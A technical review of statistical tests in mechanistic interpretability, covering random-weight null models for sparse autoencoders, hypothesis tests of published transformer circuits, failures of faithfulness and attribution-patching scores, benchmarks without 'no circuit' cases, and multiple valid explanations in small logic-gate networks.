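$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j ,$$

where each $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of one feature, $z_j$ is how active that feature is, and all but a few of the $z_j$ are zero. A language model then reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a description of it. To score the description, a language model uses it to predict where else the feature will be active. These steps will generate descriptions for any network, so a high score is the only protection against meaningless ones.

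Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how well the scores separate trained models from random ones. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. One version had new random weights throughout, on the same scale as the trained ones. Another kept the trained embeddings and randomized the other weights, and a third used Pythia's weights from before training. In a separate control, they used a trained model but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

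For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores from the trained network and the random networks overlapped. Only the control with inconsistent word vectors scored near chance. On other standard measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the activations, the trained and random networks were also closer to each other than to the control.

The features themselves were different. In one random network, a feature responded to the letters "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. A feature in the trained network responded to several words about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured the difference with entropy. If a share $p_t$ of a feature's activity falls on token $t$ (a word or piece of a word), its entropy is

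$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained network but stayed low in the random ones. Single-token features are easy to describe, which explains how a random network gets a high score.

Random weights also preserve patterns in the input. Suppose the word vectors are sparse mixtures of concepts, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$. This is still a sparse mixture of the same concepts, but their directions are now the columns of $WD$, and an autoencoder can look for them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks make their inputs sparser, but could not determine which effect matters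 more in transformers.

They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from training. Random networks had relatively low scores in the smallest Pythia models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear gap between trained and random networks. In another study, autoencoders found much more structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. Still, an average score for descriptions is weak evidence about larger language models unless the researcher has also run the random version.

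### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the feature directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ at random values, and another did the same with the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at least 0.8.

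These autoencoders scored close to the fully trained ones on standard measures. Their descriptions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. Another test measured whether editing features can change one fact without disturbing others, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its language French. On that test they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

The soft-frozen version generally came closest, but its directions are not very random. A minimum cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can change a direction a lot before it reaches the limit. Explained variance and fact editing do separate random directions from learned ones. Autoencoders with fully fixed directions explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with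 85% for trained ones, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts.

The weakest measure was sparse probing, which finds the single feature that best predicts a concept such as sentiment. In one comparison, fixed random directions and the trained autoencoder both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this tie to the number of features, because among 73,728, some will match a concept by chance.

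They also ran a positive control, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all the most common ones, so an auditor looking for a rare feature could easily find nothing even if it exists.

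Two other studies suggest better checks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores on a GPT-2 with random weights, but the features did not recur when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. It recommends checking for recurrence as well as description quality. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which reads features from a model's activations without training an autoencoder, looked for 175 known features in random versions of three models. It found none in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between word vectors that persist through random layers. Its method can therefore find few or no features in a network that has learned nothing. But the study used only one random copy of each model, and with one copy the Monte Carlo test cannot give a p-value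 below 0.5.

Computing time is one reason for using few random copies. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train each autoencoder, so a test with 20 random networks would take about 240 hours for a single layer. Probes take much less computing time to repeat.

### Choosing what to compare with

Every comparison removes something different from the original system, so a result that passes one can fail another.

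| Comparison | What a higher score than this suggests |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations are related to the labels |
| One random label per word | The probe does more than memorize words |
| All weights random | Training added to what the input already carries |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The trained layers added to the embeddings |
| Same architecture, trained on other tasks | Training on this particular task mattered |
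| Randomly rotated activations | The individual neurons matter, not just the space they span |

Randomly rotating a network's activations mixes the neurons together but preserves all distances and angles, so a linear probe does equally well before and after. Comparing the two results therefore cannot support or undermine a claim based on the probe's accuracy, although a claim that one particular neuron represents sentiment could fail the same test.

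*PhysSAE* (2026) ran into this problem with shuffled labels. It looked for concepts that vary smoothly over space and time in networks that solve physics equations. Shuffling a concept's values destroys the smoothness, so every concept easily beat its shuffled version. But an untrained network also computes many smooth functions. For its main set of equations, the study therefore required a score above the 95th percentile of 20 comparison networks, 5 untrained and 15 trained on other equations. With the usual way of computing percentiles, a network can exceed this threshold while one of the 20 still scores higher, which would give p = 0.095 in the Monte Carlo test.

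The same choice comes up for directions in activation space. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examined directions supposed to carry information about which answer a cue in a multiple-choice question points to. It compared them with random directions that match the typical spread of the activations, to see whether any ordinary direction would change the model's output as much. It also refitted the directions with shuffled answer labels, to see whether the fitting procedure alone would produce the effect.

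The result also depends on how the researcher randomizes the weights. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, networks with random weights scaled to match the trained model's resembled the trained model more than networks with Pythia's initial weights did. Using only the initial weights would have given a null model that was easier to beat.

The most serious misreading of the random-weights test is to treat a failure as proof that the information is missing. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lending model can tell where applicants live, and each application includes a postcode. A probe will probably read the postcode equally well from the activations of the trained model and those of a copy with random weights. The p-value will then be high, even though the model has the information and may base its decisions on it. The test shows only that training did not make the postcode easier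 to read. To find out whether the model uses the postcode, the auditor has to change it and see whether the decisions change.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failed explanations into four kinds. One is estimation error, which includes variation between samples and failing to correct for multiple tests. The salmon's 16 voxels are an example of this kind of error, which ordinary statistics can handle.

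Another problem is claiming that a network computes a concept after measuring only whether a probe can read it. Null models address much of this problem. In the place-name example, a comparison with random layers separated what the trained layers added from what the embeddings already contained.

A third kind, misspecification, occurs when even the best explanation of the permitted type fits poorly. For example, if a network stores a concept in a curved pattern, no linear probe will read it well. The paper recommends reporting the error that remains after the best fit, so that readers can judge whether that type of explanation was adequate.

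The fourth, which the paper describes as the deepest, is non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well. Null models do not help choose between them, because each explanation may fit the trained network far better than it fits any random copy.

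## Published circuits put to statistical tests

Researchers who publish a circuit claim to have found the parts of a network that perform a task, which a probe's accuracy cannot show. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether six published circuits each include every part the network uses for the task, and whether any of the included parts are unnecessary.

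Four of the circuits come from trained models. Two are in GPT-2 small. The indirect object identification circuit completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, supplies the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

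The other two are positive controls. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly which parts carry out the computation. One Tracr model reverses a sequence, and the other computes what proportion of the input is the letter x.

### Running a circuit without the rest of the model

A circuit's components need signals from the parts of the model outside it, so a researcher who tests the circuit alone has to replace those signals. For the greater-than task, Shi and colleagues write a corrupted prompt in which the war starts in 1901 instead of 1973, so that almost any later year is a valid answer. They run the full model on the corrupted prompt and store all its signals. Then they run the original prompt, let the signals on the circuit's edges flow normally, and use the stored signals on all the other edges. If the circuit performs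 the whole task, the output should still favor years after 1973.

To knock out the circuit, the team swapped the two groups of edges, so that the circuit's edges carried the stored signals and the rest of the model, called the complement, worked normally. For the induction circuit, the team used zeros instead of stored signals, because the circuit's discoverers had done so.

### Three strict tests

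Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\bar{C}$ its complement. Each gets a score $s$ on every prompt, such as the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit performs as well as the model. If it does, each should outscore the other about half the time. With $\Delta = s(C) - s(M)$, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \left|\Pr(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon .$$

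Shi and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the circuit should win on 40% to 60% of prompts.

The independence test checks whether the circuit contains everything relevant to the task. If so, the complement's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score:

$$H_0:\ s(\bar{C}) \perp s(M).$$

The team measured the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffled one set many times to see how much dependence arises by chance.

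The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. Let $\delta(e, C)$ be the average change in score when edge $e$ is removed from the circuit. To find out how large this change is for a useless edge, the team added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. If $e'$ is an edge added in this way and $C'$ is the enlarged circuit, the null hypothesis is

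$$H_0:\ \Pr\big(\delta(e, C) > \delta(e', C')\big) > 0.9 .$$

Removing any edge in the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an added edge in over 90% of comparisons. The circuit fails if any edge falls significantly short of that threshold after a Bonferroni correction.

| Circuit | Equivalence (prompts won) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing | Pass | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
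| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |

The Tracr circuits are equivalent to their models by design. Each circuit gives exactly the same output as its model, so neither ever outperforms the other, and the team could not run the equivalence test on these circuits.

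The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is doubtful. The paper's main results list it as passing, but the appendix describes the circuit as not minimal and reports that fewer than half of its edges were distinguishable from the added ones.

### Failing a strict test and being no better than random

A circuit can fail all three tests and still reproduce the model's behavior well. The equivalence test counts how often the model outscores the circuit but ignores by how much, so with enough prompts it will reject a circuit that scores very slightly below the model on every prompt. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often published circuits give the same answer as the full model when signals from other prompts replace everything outside the circuit. The indirect object circuit failed all the strict tests but agreed with the model 99% of the time,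 while the docstring circuit passed one and agreed only 34% of the time.

Shi and colleagues therefore added looser tests that compare each circuit with random ones. Let $F(M, C)$ be the average squared difference between the model's score and the circuit's, so that lower is better. For the sufficiency test, they drew 100 random circuits $C^r$ and tried to reject

$$H_0:\ \Pr\big(F(M, C) < F(M, C^r)\big) < 0.9 .$$

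At the 5% level, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits to pass. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size can still lack a few edges that the task depends on. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applied the same test to circuits found by an automatic method, but with a lower threshold: a circuit had to outperform 80% of random circuits. Its indirect object circuit contained 0.4% of the model's nodes and met this threshold against random circuits up to about 60% of the full model's size.

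Beating random circuits is strong evidence that a circuit includes something relevant to the task, but it does not show that the circuit is complete or free of unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues removed edges starting with the least important, and could cut about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the indirect object circuit's without making either less faithful. An auditor who treated every edge in these circuits as part of the mechanism would be wrong about many of them.

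Researchers have accepted these results to some extent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many published circuits do not pass strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

### Passing because there is too little data

In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. A circuit passes when the data fail to reject that hypothesis, so a small dataset makes passing easier.

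Whether a circuit passes the equivalence test can depend on the number of prompts. The indirect object circuit beat the model on 24% of prompts. Such a circuit would pass if it won on 2 of 10 prompts (p = 0.18) but fail if it won on 24 of 100 (p < 0.001). With six prompts, no circuit can fail, because even losing on all six gives a p-value of 0.051.

Halsey's equivalence test gives an inconclusive result instead of a pass when there is too little data. A circuit that wins exactly half the time would need roughly 70 prompts to pass with a margin of 0.1.

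The independence test has the same weakness. The induction circuit's p-value of 0.669 could mean that the rest of the model has no relevant information, or that the test was too weak to detect it. The dataset for that circuit has only 40 passages. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal. The minimality test presumes that every edge is necessary, and the Bonferroni correction makes this presumption harder to reject in circuits with many edges.

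The sufficiency test is safer for an auditor because a circuit fails unless there is enough evidence to pass it. If the researcher draws only 20 random circuits, a circuit that beats all of them still fails, with a p-value of 0.12.

### Whether the score can be trusted

All of these tests depend on a score measured after replacing part of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how researchers replace signals. Shi and colleagues saw an example in both GPT-2 circuits. When they replaced signals with ones from corrupted prompts, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone, but this did not happen when they used zeros. They concluded that knockout damage is not enough to judge a circuit.

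Geng and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether faithfulness can at least identify the better of two circuits with the same number of parts. They ran four automatic discovery methods 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models. Two of the methods, edge attribution patching (EAP) and a version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), use gradients to score edges. ACDC removes edges one at a time and measures the effect of each removal, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep.

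The researchers scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, in the greater-than task, how often it gave a valid year. A misranking is a pair in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts. The table compares circuits from the same method and gives losses in percentage points.

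| Method | Misranked, signals from other prompts | Average loss | Misranked, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

When the replacement signals came from other prompts, as is standard, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The losses were usually small. The team ran each test prompt three times with different replacement signals, so on tasks with one answer per prompt, a loss of one percentage point is 3 runs out of 300. Some misrankings may come from the choice of prompts, or may occur because one measure compares whole probability distributions and the other compares single answers. Two other faithfulness metrics had similar error rates.

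Scoring a circuit with zero ablation is much riskier than scoring it with signals from other prompts. Geng and colleagues made random edits to the published greater-than circuit and scored the results both ways. Faithfulness misranked 53.4% of pairs under zero ablation, with an average loss of 25.5 points, compared with 4.4% of pairs when they used signals from other prompts.

### How replacing signals changes the circuit's behavior

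Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components no longer behave as they do in the intact model.

Suppose a component computes $\max(0, a + b)$. The signal $a$ carries the answer and is −1 for one answer and −3 for the other, while $b$ comes from elsewhere in the model and is always 4. In the intact model, the component outputs 3 or 1, and later layers can use the difference. If the circuit leaves out the source of $b$ and the researcher replaces $b$ with zero, the component outputs 0 for both answers and appears useless. A circuit built around a weaker component that doesn't need $b$ would then score higher. Replacing $b$ with its average value, 4, would leave the component's outputs unchanged.

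To test this explanation, the team chose 100 misranked pairs in which the error also appeared on new prompts and the loss was at least half a point. They kept both circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some edges outside them. They tried up to 50 random sets of edges per pair and counted a success only if the same set corrected the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of edges was enough.

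This is good evidence that context distortion can cause misranking, but the 96% figure does not apply to misrankings in general, because the team selected persistent errors. Restored signals may also give a circuit information it could not have computed. Geng and colleagues therefore offer restoration as a diagnosis, not as a better score. They also point out that a circuit can give the right answers without being the mechanism the model uses.

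A circuit can also score high on faithfulness even though it combines two separate mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two unrelated tasks in one dataset, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than an empty circuit. The circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. When they ran discovery on the mixture, they got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Almost all of its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

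Examples of what researchers regard as a single task can depend on different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. The usual procedure averages scores over all examples and returns one circuit, so it cannot report that the examples depend on different mechanisms.

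### Errors in gradient-based scores

Before anyone can test a circuit, a discovery method has to propose one, and the fast methods can give individual components the wrong scores. Suppose that patching changes a component's activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$, and that $m$ is the model's output score. The true effect is

$$\Delta = m(a + \delta) - m(a).$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch as $\hat{\Delta} = \nabla m(a) \cdot \delta$, the slope at the starting point times the size of the change. This is exact only if the output changes along a straight line.

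If the output is $m(a) = 2a - a^2$ and a patch changes $a$ from 0 to 2, the output is 0 before and after the patch, so the true effect is 0. The slope at $a = 0$ is 2, so attribution patching gives an estimated effect of $2 \times 2 = 4$. A researcher who ranked components by this score could put one with no effect at the top.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with the next term of the Taylor series:

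$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla m(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$, which describes how the slope changes. In the example, $H = -2$, so the correction is ½ × (−2) × 2² = −4 and the corrected effect is 0. A program can compute $H\delta$ without building the whole matrix, by taking the gradient of $\nabla m \cdot \delta$. This needs only one additional backward pass through the network.

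Earlier fixes targeted the curvature in the component itself. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}.$$

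In the example, $\tilde{R} = 1$, which means the error may be as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much, so the score is better for choosing which components to recheck than for rejecting them.

One correction step can overshoot if the patch is large, so Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

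| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, recalling facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works well for two of these, but it leaves a large error in the fact task and makes the results for Pythia worse unless the researcher uses several steps. The table includes only the heads that matter most, so it does not show how often the method gives a high score to a head that does nothing.

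In GPT-2 small, one head in the indirect object circuit ranks 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A corrected score ranks it 12th. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads by the uncorrected score would have missed this head and included a less important one.

Better estimates also help an auditor who wants to show that no head accounts for more than 5% of an effect. But the correction only brings the estimate closer to the result of exact patching, which can miss a head that has a backup.

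### Benchmarks without an empty case

To learn how often a tool reports a circuit where none exists, researchers would need test cases where the correct answer is "no circuit". Neither of the two main circuit benchmarks, InterpBench and MIB, includes such cases.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) provide 86 small transformers, each with one known circuit. They wanted models closer to ordinary trained ones than those Tracr produces, whose weights are mostly zero. To train each model, they assign each step of a known program to a part of the network. During training, they copy a signal from one input's run into another's, make the same swap in the program, and penalize the network if the two outputs differ. They also swap signals in parts with no assigned step and penalize any change in the output.

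InterpBench is useful for counting false edges because researchers know which parts of its models should not matter. It cannot measure how often a method reports a circuit where none exists, since every model contains one. Gupta and colleagues caution that the models are very small and perform only one task each, so results may not carry over to large language models.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) present in *MIB*, mainly uses ordinary language models whose true circuits are unknown. Entrants submit either a score for every component or nine circuits of increasing size, with limits from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. The benchmark computes each circuit's faithfulness,

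$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. It then measures how far $f$ is from 1 across all the sizes. A perfect result is 0, and random circuits score about 0.75 on GPT-2 small.

An entrant who believed there was no circuit would have no good way to report it. If they submitted nine empty circuits, each would have a faithfulness of 0. The benchmark's formula also counts the full model as a final point with a faithfulness of 1, so the submission would score about 0.75, the same as random guessing.

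MIB also includes one model with a known circuit, and grades methods on how well they rank the circuit's true edges above the others. The best method scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exact edge patching scored 0.28. Mueller and colleagues think this may be because they ran it on fewer examples. The grade depends only on the order of the edges, so a method can score well without determining whether any edge matters.

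The benchmark also excludes some cases where a method may have no circuit to find. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB that, like the original benchmark, used only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. GPT-2 small gets 0% on addition and 6% on multiple-choice questions about colors, so both are excluded. This threshold makes sense for comparing methods that explain successful behavior. But a model that cannot add has no working addition circuit, and running the same methods on it would show how often they return one anyway.

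Empty cases, where the model shows no behavior to explain, would need a different score. If a model cannot do the task, $m(M)$ may be almost equal to $m(\varnothing)$, and the faithfulness formula would then divide by a number close to zero. Tiny random differences could produce a very high or very low score. A benchmark with empty cases would first have to check whether the model shows any behavior to explain, and then count how often each method proposes a circuit when the model shows none.

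## Small networks in which many different sites pass every test

A language model has too many possible circuits to test them all, so a researcher who finds one that works cannot tell whether it is the only one. In a network of a few neurons, a program can check every candidate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks trained on logic gates, and found that almost every network had more than one explanation that scored perfectly on the usual criteria.

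The main example is a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. One way to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are 1 (AND), then output 1 if OR is true and AND is false. A complete explanation lists steps like these and names the neurons that carry out each one.

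### Counting the explanations

The team searched in two directions. In the first, they started with the network and ran every possible circuit on its own, with all other neurons and connections deleted. They counted a circuit as perfect if it still computed XOR without error. They then tried to label each neuron in the circuit with a logic gate. A label was valid if a cutoff on the neuron's activation separated the cases where the gate outputs 1 from those where it outputs 0.

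Starting with a formula for XOR, the program looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. It tested them with interchange interventions, which are activation patches with a prediction attached. For the input (1, 1), OR and AND are both 1, so the formula gives 0. If the AND value comes from the input (0, 0) instead, AND becomes 0 and the formula gives 1. A neuron that holds the AND value should behave the same way: copying its activation from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (1, 1) should change the network's output to 1. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy,

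$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network}(b \leftarrow s) = \text{formula}(b \leftarrow s)\big],$$

where $b$ is the input being run, $s$ is the input that supplies the replacement value, and $N$ is the number of inputs. XOR has four inputs and therefore 16 pairs. An alignment between formula and network is perfect if they agree on all 16 for every intermediate value.

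In the XOR network, the program found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid labelings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The team also searched in the other direction, starting with a formula and looking for parts of the network that matched it. They tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each formula.

These totals overstate how many different mechanisms there are. The 85 circuits can include pairs that differ only by an unneeded connection. Many labelings also differ only in cases that never arise. For example, Méloux and colleagues list in detail the explanations for a second XOR network, in which one neuron receives signals from a NAND neuron (0 only if both inputs are 1) and a NOR neuron (1 only if both are 0). With the same cutoff, the program could label the receiving neuron "OR" or "copy of the first signal". The two labels disagree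 only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can produce.

Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fit the second network, with 12 possible alignments in total. Two of the four are the same formula with the labels 0 and 1 swapped at the intermediate steps. All 12 alignments put the AND step in the same neuron, but the OR step could be in either of two others. A tool would therefore be right to name a single neuron for AND, but its choice of one for OR would be arbitrary.

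### Larger networks and random ones

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. This kind of exhaustive search can also find nothing, and the medians exclude the networks where it did.

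Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one labeled circuit. A tool that presented one explanation as the only one would therefore have been wrong on at least 98% of these networks.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, but many usually remained. The team suggests that a network trained on more gates uses its neurons more efficiently.

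Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate, though they give no counts. Unlike the dead salmon, a random network that computes AND does contain a mechanism for a tool to find. The result shows only that the ambiguity does not depend on training.

To test whether the problem disappears at a larger scale, the team trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 input pixels and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a narrow part small enough to search exhaustively. That part alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Any perfect circuit for the whole network could end in any of these, so the whole network has either none or at least 3,209.

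### Two pathways that each suffice

Overdetermination is one cause of this ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives about the smallest possible example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B .$$

Setting either $A$ or $B$ alone to 0 changes nothing, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who ablates components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. A method that prunes a component whenever its removal does no harm would delete the first one it tested and then have to keep the other, so the order of the tests would decide which component it reported.

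Faithfulness does not distinguish between the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B}, because all three reproduce the output exactly. Only the empty circuit makes errors. Asking for the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No other general preference can break the tie, because swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the model unchanged. Either one is also misleading, because it leaves out a pathway that the model has. Stricter tests would not help either. {A} would fail Shi and colleagues' independence test, because $B$ still tracks the output, and {A, B} would fail their minimality test.

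Forcing each component to a value and comparing the result with each circuit's prediction does help. A circuit predicts no change when the researcher intervenes on a component outside it.

| Intervention | Full model's output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
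| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

If $X$ is 0 and the researcher sets $A$ to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when the researcher sets $B$ to 1. Only {A, B} predicts the output correctly in every row. Setting $A$ to 1 is an interchange intervention, because 1 is the value $A$ would have on the other input.

Adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit, and in this example the researcher knows which ones to add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls finding the right interventions in a larger network an open problem, because two pathways may be redundant on some inputs and not on others. Ablating both pathways together would also reveal them, but a larger network has many combinations to test. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

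### Why patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation can give opposite answers about the same redundant component. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains why with a simplified model. Several components, which he calls carriers, each add an amount to a score, and the model's decision depends on whether the score is above or below 0. If carrier $i$ adds $c_i$ to the score, patching it from a donor input into a receiver input and ablating it on the receiver have these effects:

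$$\text{change from patching} = c_i(\text{donor}) - c_i(\text{receiver}), \qquad \text{change from ablation} = -\,c_i(\text{receiver}) .$$

Patching measures the difference between two inputs, and ablation measures the carrier's level on one of them. Neither number limits the other.

In his example, the receiver's score is −1, so it has to rise by more than 1 to flip the decision. Each carrier adds −1/2 on the receiver and 1 on the donor. Patching any one carrier raises the score by 3/2, to 1/2, which flips the decision. Ablating any one raises the score by only 1/2, to −1/2, which does not. With three carriers, ablating all of them at once would also raise the score by 3/2 and flip the decision.

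An auditor who only patched might stop after finding that the first carrier tested controls the decision, while one who only ablated would find that no carrier matters. It takes both results to suggest that the carriers are redundant.

Khemais saw the same disagreement between patching and ablation in a small transformer he had trained to look up values in a list. Each question contains either the key itself or a coded version of it, and a marker indicates which. Patching the output of one part of the first layer flipped the answer in 17 of 20 test pairs. After he ablated the weights feeding that part, the network still answered 57% of the affected type of question correctly. This supports his point that the two methods measure different things, but it is weaker evidence of redundancy, because his search had found only one component in that network that was enough to flip the answer when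 patched. In five other networks trained on the same task, the search found at least two.

### Self-repair and refusal in language models

In larger language models, there is also self-repair, or the Hydra effect: when a researcher ablates an attention layer, later layers may change their behavior and make up for the loss. Khemais points out that the ablation score then comes from a network that has already repaired part of the damage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that earlier work found backup heads of this kind in the circuit that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John.

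A weak ablation effect can occur without self-repair. In the example with the carriers, no component compensates for another, yet ablation still misses every carrier. To test for self-repair, a researcher can ablate a component while holding the later components at their original values, then ablate it again with the later components free to respond. If the damage is greater when the later components are held fixed, they were compensating.

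In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found many interchangeable sites for refusal, a behavior that matters to auditors. They wanted to make chat models refuse harmful requests more often by deleting rows of weights, each of which produces one number in a layer's output. They used two attribution methods to find rows that push the model toward complying with harmful requests but not with similar harmless ones. The methods were integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the network and divides it among the components at each layer.

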